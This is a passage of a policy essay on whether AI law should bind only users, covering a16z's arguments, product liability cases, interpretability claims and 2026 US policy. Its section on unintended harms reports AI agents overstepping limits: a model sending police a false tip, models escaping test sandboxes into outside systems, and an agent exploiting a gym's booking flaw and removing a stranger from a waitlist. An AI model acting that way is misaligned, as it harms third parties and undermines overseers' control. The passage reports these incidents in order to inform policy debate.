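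Two weeks after the July podcast, the Commerce Department's report on open-weight models advised against restricting them for now. In October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. Sullivan told the podcast host Nathan Labenz that it directed the security agencies to adopt AI faster, and Buchanan said it also offered the companies help protecting their work from spies. In its last days, the administration came closest to controlling models as secrets with the short-lived rule on exporting the weights of closed models, but that rule did not classify any research.

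This record is good evidence that the administration was not classifying mathematics or closing start-ups while it was in office. It is weaker evidence about what officials said in the conversation, because Andreessen told Douthat that they were describing an agenda that would continue into a second term, which Biden did not serve.

### The story's return

On 1 March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied "True" to a recording of the Weiss interview and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. The post drew nearly 60 million views that day, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring group. In describing the recording, the group discusses the two or three big companies and the fate of start-ups but does not mention the classification of mathematics.

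Sacks did not work in Biden's White House and gave no sign that he had attended the meetings, so his endorsement does not add a firsthand account. Even if his remark about Anthropic is correct, it shows only where some officials later worked, not what they said in 2024. MRC Free Speech America went further, writing that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the plan.

He was writing during a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company sought to limit the military's use of it. Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026) reports that Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. The old recording let him connect that accusation to Biden.

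## If AI is a tool, should the law bind only its users?

The core of the AI policy of Andreessen's firm is that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. This idea draws on the neutrality thesis, which holds that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that responsibility therefore lies with its users. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

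### What neutrality implies

Most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality thesis, and Heyndels says explicit defences of it are hard to find. The clear exception is a 2014 paper by Joseph Pitt, which takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument before criticising it. If an object contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining it, and Pitt thinks nobody can. He argues that critics who look for a value in the plans of a road bridge can point only to a number giving the bridge's height. For Pitt, a value is something that moves a person to act, so values belong to the people who design, buy and use things.

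Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous essay on the other side of the debate, Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986). The essay describes about two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, the builder Robert Moses kept them low so that buses could not pass under them, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from the beach. Some scholars dispute the story, as Miller acknowledges.

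Winner has better examples for a debate about AI, because nobody in them meant any harm. For decades, buses, buildings and pavements kept disabled people out of much of public life, mostly because of neglect. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California perfected, cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The growers used the machine as its designers intended, so a law against misuse would not have prevented these losses.

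Later authors tried to define more precisely when an object has values built in. Van de Poel and Kroes, whom Miller summarises, point to sea dikes, whose function of keeping water out is hard to separate from the value of safety. Verbeek argues that a gun's mere presence changes a confrontation by making one person a potential gunman and the other a potential victim. Miller is wary of relying on experience. The rifle he carried for about three years of military service felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He proposes instead that an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to serve that value and those features have no other reasonable justification. A city bench with bars that stop homeless people from lying down meets this test.

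Anthropic releases its models with safeguards against hacking but, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), runs models without those safeguards in cybersecurity tests. A developer therefore decides how much a model will help hackers before any of them use it. Good design cannot prevent every bad use, but it makes some uses harder than others.

Pitt could accept all of this and keep his thesis, but the thesis would still not support a16z's claim that the law should bind only users. Miller gives the example of engineers choosing between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper new one. How much evidence of safety they demand depends on how they weigh safety against cost. Pitt accepts that people's decisions depend on their values, and denies only that decisions about technology are special. If the ceiling fell, his view would put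 the blame on people, who could include the engineers. The slogan about guns compares the gun with the gunman and leaves out the company that made the gun.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) starts from a premise close to Pitt's, that the problem lies mainly with AI's creators rather than the technology, and concludes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the neutrality thesis "seems to absolve" inventors of the ill effects of what they make. But it absolves them only if they have done all that anyone could reasonably expect of them, which has to be judged for each product.

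### The case for regulating use

The firm's own version of the policy relies more on practical reasons than on philosophy. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, summarised the advice they had sent to the White House. They wrote that American law has for decades governed how people use technology, not how companies make it. For example, no law dictates how to build a computer, but it is illegal to use one to hurt somebody. They wanted officials to enforce existing laws on fraud, consumer protection, civil rights and competition, and to fill any gaps. Under their proposal, nobody accused of breaking those laws could use AI as an excuse.

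The remark about computers is slightly wrong. Since the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission has limited the radio interference that personal computers may cause, and manufacturers have to test their computers for it before selling them. This duty on manufacturers is modest, and the industry has thrived under it.

In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, complains that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate". His colleague Collin McCune could not think of a case in the firm's portfolio where it was asking for zero regulation. Midha's demand for zero liability for models is consistent with this only if the regulation falls on someone other than the model's developer. Perault also points out that the firm's funds run for ten years, so it has no financial interest in people having bad experiences with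 AI products. This is a believable reason for an investor to want some rules, but it does not settle whom those rules should bind.

The best reason for binding users is that they know what they are using the model for. A swindler who uses a model to write a fraudulent letter knows it is a fraud, but the model's developer doesn't know in advance what letters people will request. Making developers pay for harms that no amount of care could have prevented would make models more expensive without making them safer.

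Open-weight models strengthen the point, because other people can train a published model further and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge. A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, so a rule that requires ongoing control is much easier for OpenAI to follow than for a university that publishes its models.

Fixed costs also hurt small firms more. McCune contrasts five people in a garage with a company that has a thousand people working on compliance, and Perault says that many of the firm's start-ups have no general counsel. A safety programme costing $500,000 a year would take up a quarter of a start-up's $2 million annual budget, but 0.0005 percent of a larger company's $100 billion budget.

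Legislators can meet much of this last objection by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California did in SB 53. Perault is not reassured to hear that a rule will cover only three or five companies, because a16z wants many companies to compete at the frontier. The exemption does only postpone the cost until a company grows, but by then it has more money to pay. The arguments from foresight and modified weights are harder to answer with an exemption. Opponents of model-level rules usually defend these two arguments by analogy.

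### Hammers, cars, databases and motors

Perault gives the example of hammers, and is right that no special statute governs how manufacturers make them. But general product law makes manufacturers liable for defective ones. In *Dunham v. Vaughan & Bushnell* (1969), a man was using a hammer to connect a tractor to a manure spreader when a chip flew off its face and destroyed the sight in one eye. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $50,000 award against the companies that had made and sold the hammer. If the man had attacked a neighbour with it, he alone would have been liable.

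Another common argument compares regulating AI developers to making a carmaker pay for an accident after a driver has modified the car. Since 1966, federal law has required carmakers to certify that their cars meet safety standards and to notify owners of dangerous defects. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker must also take reasonable care to protect people in a collision. The court reasoned that crashes are foreseeable even if, as General Motors had argued, nobody buys a car in order to crash it. Similarly, an AI developer can expect that some users will attempt fraud, even if it doesn't know which ones.

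Manufacturers have significant legal protection when customers modify their products. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and New York's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for a worker's injury. The same court limited that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a teenage employee had lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard the supermarket had removed. The court held that a manufacturer might still have a duty to warn people about the danger of using the machine without its guard. A jury put 5 percent of the blame on the manufacturer and 95 percent on the supermarket, and a second jury found the boy one-third responsible for his injury.

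The car analogy therefore favors developers of open-weight models, though they still need to consider modification. The analogy also does not account for copying. A driver who disables the brakes changes one car, while someone who removes a model's safeguards can post the modified model for everyone. Carmakers can also recall defective cars, but developers cannot recall open-weight models, which is a reason to require less of them after release and more before it.

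Midha's comparison with databases is more favourable to developers. American software companies usually limit their liability through licence terms, and courts often leave purely financial losses to contract law. If a swindler keeps a list of victims in a database, nobody expects the company that wrote the database software to pay. But the law still places duties on some suppliers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, companies that compile credit files must follow reasonable procedures to keep them accurate. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which is being phased in until December 2027, requires makers of most commercial software to look for security flaws and fix them.

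Unlike a database, which returns what somebody stored in it, a model composes an answer that nobody may have written before, so there is often no earlier author to blame if the answer is wrong. Liability can then depend heavily on how a court classifies the source of the information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become gravely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not bring a product liability claim against the publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other decisions had treated as products, and called them "highly technical tools", so being a tool was a reason to hold a chart's maker liable.

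Ng's electric motor is the most carefully chosen of these comparisons, because a motor, like a model, is a general component that other companies build into products. But legislators regulate motors as well as blenders. Federal law has set minimum efficiency standards for many industrial motors since 1997. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law makes the seller of a component liable for injuries if the component itself is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in building it into a product and the combination caused the harm. If a sound motor ends up in a badly designed blender, only the blender company is normally liable.

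This division of responsibility works only if the blender company knows what it is buying. A motor's maker can state its voltage, speed and power on a label, and an engineer can check them. A language model's developer cannot list everything the model will do, and a company that builds on the model often cannot see how it was trained. The motor also gives the builder of a guided bomb little that he could not get elsewhere. A model might add far more if it supplied the expertise, so whether the comparison holds for weapons depends on the model's marginal risk.

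The United States has something close to a use-only rule for one product, guns. In 2005, after cities had sued gunmakers over shootings, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The Supreme Court unanimously relied on the act in 2025 to stop a suit by Mexico. The gun industry needed a statute to get this protection, and the statute still allows some claims over defective guns and illegal sales, so exempting AI developers from all liability for their models would give them more protection than Congress gave gunmakers.

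### Who pays when three parties are at fault?

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes the weights of a language model. The developer's own tests have shown that the model sometimes confuses a medicine's total daily dose with a single dose. Fixing the error would cost $400,000, but the developer neither fixes nor discloses it. A small company adapts the model into an app for people who look after relatives at home, and to save money it drops a step that would have sent dosing questions to a pharmacist. A woman follows the app's advice about her father's medicine without reading the label. He spends weeks in hospital, and his losses come to $900,000.

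In American law a product can be defective because one item came out differently from the design, because a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, or because the maker failed to warn of such a risk. The developer in this case has a problem with both design and warnings. A common test of reasonable care, which the judge Learned Hand put into algebra in 1947, treats someone as careless for skipping a precaution if

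B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the developer should have expected two injuries like this one among all the model's users, the expected loss comes to $1.8 million. Leaving the error in place to save $400,000 was unreasonable.

Suppose a jury puts 30 percent of the fault on the developer, 50 percent on the company and 20 percent on the daughter, in a state where each pays only its own share. "Use" can mean only what the daughter did, or it can also include the company's decision to put the model in a medical app. Perault's examples of harmful use include breaches of consumer protection law, so he would probably include the company.

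| | Only the end user answers | The end user and the app company answer | All three answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $0 | $270,000 |
| App company | $0 | $450,000, or $720,000 if it takes on the developer's share | $450,000 |
| Daughter | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

If only the end user is liable, the father can claim only from his own daughter, for a fifth of his losses. If the app company is liable too, either the father goes without the developer's $270,000 share, or a small company pays it for an error that the developer knew about but didn't disclose. The second outcome is awkward for a16z, which wants to protect start-ups, because many start-ups build on larger companies' models. European small firms made a similar complaint about Mensch's proposal in 2023.

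Under both use-only rules, the developer also faces no liability whether or not it spends the $400,000, although it alone knew of the error and could have corrected it for everyone at once. A paying customer might have demanded a guarantee, as Mensch expected, but the app company downloaded the model for free and had little bargaining power.

The developer doesn't always pay under the shared rule. If it had published the test results and the company had ignored them, most of the developer's 30 percent would move to the company. The developer would probably owe nothing if the company's own training had caused the error. If the daughter had set out to poison her father, a court would probably treat her crime as the legal cause, unless the developer had particular reason to expect it. Judges and juries can consider in each case what the developer could foresee and how others modified the model,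 so a blanket exemption is unnecessary.

But they do so slowly and at great expense. A small developer might win every case and still go bankrupt paying its lawyers, which is the best surviving argument for a clear exemption. Chinmayi Sharma notes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court, and she would rather prevent bad products than compensate the people they injure. Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced within months for the Covid pandemic, some in four weeks. Researchers who evaluated the tools found basic errors and judged none ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. The hospitals were users who meant well, and punishing them would have done little to fix the errors.

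### "Just a tool" as an argument for regulation

People who think AI is overrated can also want its makers held responsible for it. In March 2023 four critics of AI hype, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They thought the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary, but wrote that the companies that build and deploy these systems should be responsible for making them safe and accountable for what they produce. Andreessen also scorns talk of machine minds, but the four critics reached the opposite conclusion about regulation.

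Lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, took a similar position that spring. They warned companies to learn an AI product's foreseeable risks before selling it, and not to expect to escape blame by calling the technology a black box. They also said the law on deception can apply to a company that makes or sells a tool effectively designed to deceive, even if the tool has other purposes.

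The agency tested that theory on Rytr, a company whose writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words. In 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews that were probably false, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside the order against Rytr. The agency had accepted the neutrality argument, at least for a tool with many honest uses and little evidence of actual harm.

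Developers did worse in a Florida suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, the judge who had declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech also let product liability claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped build it into the app. The same rule applies to a company that supplies a blender's motor and helps build it into the blender. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

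In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over unsafe design and missing warnings. Companies that deploy a system would be liable if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it. The European Union has already passed a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer, and free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. These provisions address much of the complaint about modified weights and volunteer developers without exempting everyone who trains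 a model.

### When no user intended the harm

The cases so far have involved a careless or malicious person. But in 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which a model did something harmful or improper that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude models did on real websites and servers during the company's testing and internal use. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) recounts that a model ran commands on a university's server and that, in another case, Claude searched a state agency's database without paying the fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

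In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Pennsylvania makes it a crime for people to offer the police information about an offence when they know they have none. The crime depends on a person's knowledge, and nobody at Anthropic wrote the tip or asked for it, so there is no obvious offender.

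Anthropic might face a credible negligence claim, which would not require proof of bad intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's report, says Claude's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic was the user as well as the developer, so even a law that binds only users could apply to it.

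Other incidents were more serious. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic wrote that in all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected it. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

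The rate was far higher in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards were off. Tests in which a model is asked to break into something don't reliably show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

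In *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, Adamya Sharma (2026) describes an Australian case in which the user of an AI agent was not its developer. A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Claude, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software, reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed a stranger from a waiting list. Andrew had not asked it to do that. Laws against hacking generally require intent, which he lacked, and it is hard to identify a precaution he neglected.

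A legislature could make people liable for whatever their agents do, much as employers are liable for their employees. That would still regulate use, and it would make people more careful about what they delegate. But it would hold Andrew liable for behaviour he could neither predict nor correct. The gym's software supplier could have fixed the flaw, OpenClaw's developers could have limited what the agent could do unasked, and Anthropic could change the model. After the October report, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, and Rijo notes that, by the company's account, its new monitoring tools blocked every case it had described. A rule that binds only users would not require Anthropic to change its training or monitor its models.

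## How did low estimates of AI's abilities support the case against regulation?

If AI models can do little harm, lawmakers have little reason to place duties on their developers, and nobody needs to decide whether developers or users should be held responsible. Between 2023 and 2025, several opponents of AI laws claimed that AI is less capable, less novel or less autonomous than others say. Most of these claims described existing models, but SB 1047 mainly concerned models that nobody had built yet. A true claim about the models of 2024 could count against the bill only if later models would be much the same, or if lawmakers could safely wait to find out.

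### The black box

The open letter that Andreessen and Horowitz sent to President Biden in November 2023 mainly defended open-source AI, but it also made a scientific claim. The signatories wrote that safety advocates often call AI models a "black box" because nobody can follow the logic behind their conclusions, and that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". a16z used the same sentence in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models. Casado made the same claim to the US Senate that December.

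The other signatories included LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by two advocates of halting AI development. If the claim had been true, it would have weakened the case for safety tests, because engineers could have looked inside a model for dangerous tendencies. It would also have made a safety law much cheaper to obey.

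The signatories did not say which advances they meant. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, suspected that Anthropic's publicity for its research had given them the idea. A running language model produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and one position in a list often responds to several unrelated things. A month before the letter, Anthropic's researchers had published a way of training a second network to rewrite those lists as combinations of features that people could recognise, such as legal language or DNA sequences. This was progress, but they had done it on a single-layer toy model.

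Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of models, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". Carmack later said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. According to If Anyone Builds It, no signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government. The Trump administration in effect corrected it in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped write, described the inner workings of frontier systems as poorly understood.

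Researchers have since learned to find some faults by examining a model's internal activations. In 2024 the laboratory Transluce studied a small Llama model that ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Some of the activations that responded most strongly to the question also responded to the attacks of 11 September, to dates and to Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. The work was impressive, but any programmer could have fixed the same fault in an ordinary five-line program in a minute.

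The problem remained unsolved in November 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. Researchers have misunderstood even tiny networks. In 2023 one team explained how small networks had learned a set of operations from algebra. A second team found the explanation incomplete the next year and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both had missed part of the answer. Larger models are harder to study. One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with 9 billion weights, and it still can't be used on the largest models. Nanda has given up on complete understanding. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea "hasn't really panned out".

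Partial understanding can still be useful. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to hide bad behaviour from ordinary tests, and other researchers then detected it in the models' activations. They also think developers should generally be free to release models without fully understanding them, unless the stakes are high. So a16z's being wrong doesn't show that SB 1047 was a good bill, but it does mean that legislators couldn't assume engineers knew what a model would do, and had to rely on tests of behaviour, which can miss things.

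### LeCun's dogs and cats

LeCun's comparisons with animals became the most familiar low estimate of AI's abilities. In June 2023 he told an audience in Paris that language models were not even as intelligent as a dog. He said they could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns to do in minutes. In May 2024 he wrote on X that researchers needed the beginning of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently worked out how to control systems much smarter than people.

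He had an argument behind the jokes. People learn most of what they know about the world by looking at it and acting in it, while language models had learned mostly from text. In 2024 he estimated that a leading model had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by his figures the optic nerves carry 2 × 10^7 bytes a second, so the child has taken in

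16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^7 ≈ 10^15 bytes,

or about fifty times as much. LeCun concluded that no amount of text would produce human-like intelligence, and that researchers needed a different kind of system, one that learns to predict what its actions will do. Unlike most of the claims in this debate, his was therefore about future models as well as existing ones.

Comparing raw amounts of visual data and text exaggerates the difference, because one second of vision looks much like the next and text is far more condensed. Children born blind also learn to reason well. But the main problem with using the comparison against SB 1047 is that it ranks minds on a single scale. A cat can plan its jumps well but can't find a flaw in a power company's software. The bill's list of critical harms included large cyberattacks, for which a model needs to be good at code but needs little understanding of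 the physical world.

### Casado's case for marginal risk

Casado made a more careful argument after the veto. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, an essay for Fortune, asked lawmakers to keep the existing rules for computer systems until they understood the marginal risk of AI. He thought that research on the question still consisted largely of hypotheticals. In the meantime, he warned, new approaches would fail as attempts to "regulate math" or to build back doors into encryption had failed. (He was kinder to export controls on chips, which he thought had probably done some good.)

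Academics were using the idea of marginal risk before a16z did. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a procedure for measuring it. An analyst first names a specific threat, such as phishing, and establishes how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers checked earlier studies of AI risk against this procedure and found that most had left out some of the steps.

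Casado's definition is narrower than theirs. He describes marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy. A tool that made ordinary hacking ten times cheaper would greatly increase risk in the usual sense, but arguably wouldn't create a new class of risk.

He gives two examples of false alarms. In 2019 many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. By 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years, and he wrote that they had minimal effect on the threats people face. People had also predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example of this. Both points are largely fair. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, fearing fake news and spam, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A consultant did use a cloned voice of Biden to discourage people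 from voting in New Hampshire's primary, but nobody has shown that deepfakes changed the result in November. A legislature that had acted on either warning might have done more harm than good.

Past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence next time. They are weaker evidence against SB 1047, which targeted catastrophes and set a threshold tens of thousands of times the computing power used to train GPT-2. In his essay, Casado also praises AI systems that diagnose better than doctors and drive more safely than people. If AI could already outperform doctors, it is hard to see why it would remain harmless when used by a hacker.

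Casado's policy also depends on somebody producing the evidence. Developers can test a model before release, which outsiders usually can't, and SB 1047 would have required them to. At a Fortune conference that same week, Casado appeared with Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped write a proposal for evidence-based AI policy. She too thought lawmakers were rushing, but her proposal called for more transparency about how companies design models and better monitoring of harms after release, Brice (2024) reports in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. Casado conceded at the conference that liability for developers was "maybe" worth trying with AI, though it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

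### A trial with 153 novices

The best experiment on marginal risk so far gives his side real support. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, so the comparison measured what AI adds to a search engine.

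Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group had a lower opinion of the models at the end than in the second week.

However, so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Some results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further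 on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results are strong evidence against any claim made in 2025 that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist. They are weaker evidence about what a trained biologist with bad intentions could do, and they don't directly test later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once*, warning of a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. Their warning is a forecast from two people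 whose companies sell AI, and it is weaker evidence than a trial.

### Vance and Sacks

In February 2025 the scepticism became government policy. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that heavy regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* links the speech to a view then common among Trump's officials, that people were dramatically overstating the dangers of AI. Vance still compared AI's promise to that of the steam engine. He also suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might be trying to crush smaller rivals. His case against regulation, based on regulatory capture and lost growth, depended on a low estimate of AI's risks but not of its abilities.

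In August 2025 Sacks made claims on X about AI's capabilities that people could check. He wrote that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong, and said they were based on the assumption that one leading model would improve itself so quickly that it left all others behind. Instead, he wrote, the top companies' models scored about the same on standard tests, kept overtaking one another and were starting to specialise. He added that the models set no goals of their own and that people had to prompt them and check their work. He allowed that this could change.

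Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead, and this was a fair point against a particular forecast. But legislators can't judge how dangerous the models are from how closely the companies are matched. If five companies have similar models and one of those models can break into a bank, the other four probably can too, or will soon. Similar scores are therefore a reason to expect that a dangerous ability will spread quickly.

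In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. This focus was close to what Casado had asked for, and it meant the government still had people who knew how to test a model for hacking ability.

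### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It limited access to selected organisations and formed a group with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and others to repair important software before attackers obtained a similar model. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, report that some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. The UK's AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI products, tested the model and called it a "step up" over its predecessors, able to exploit systems with weak security.

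Sacks told his podcast audience to take Anthropic's warning seriously. He said one always had to ask whether a warning from the company was part of its "Chicken Little routine", but this one was "more on the real side". He reasoned that models that get better at writing code also get better at finding bugs, and therefore at finding security holes and combining them into an attack. That reasoning is sound, and it doesn't depend on having seen Mythos. Anyone who watched models improve at programming in 2025 could have reached the same conclusion, and some of the people he had called doomers did.

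Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, expected other companies to have equally capable systems within months, and Chinese developers to release open-weight models with the same abilities a year to eighteen months after that. Governments now faced a danger that Casado had described as hypothetical sixteen months earlier, in December 2024, and they could expect many companies to have such systems soon.

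The administration began to act before it had a policy. Officials opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, citing security, though no law required the company to ask. The National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, while others worked to get Mythos to more agencies. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their new models. Platformer called the new mood "something that resembles a mild panic"; its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

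An early draft of Trump's executive order asked companies to share models up to 90 days before release. Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off the signing in May because he worried the order could "get in the way" of competing with China. CIO Dive attributes his decision to pushback from industry. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

Under this order, the National Security Agency and two other agencies design a classified test, and the government asks for early access to a model only if it scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). The government also helps choose which companies receive a model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump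 Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) adds that the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order therefore combines the use-level enforcement that a16z had always wanted with voluntary review of models.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says that Trump's voluntary framework closely mirrors Biden's, but the two differ in ways that matter to the older argument. Biden required developers to report the results of their own tests. Trump asks for the model itself, which is more intrusive, but lets developers refuse. His order also relies on what a model can do, rather than on a count of operations as Biden's did. Capability is the better measure, but the test is classified, so outsiders can't check it or argue that its threshold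 is wrong.

Lawyers saw the order as a change of direction with few legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it imposes no formal obligations on developers, but sees it as a recognition that the government may need some role in the release of powerful models.

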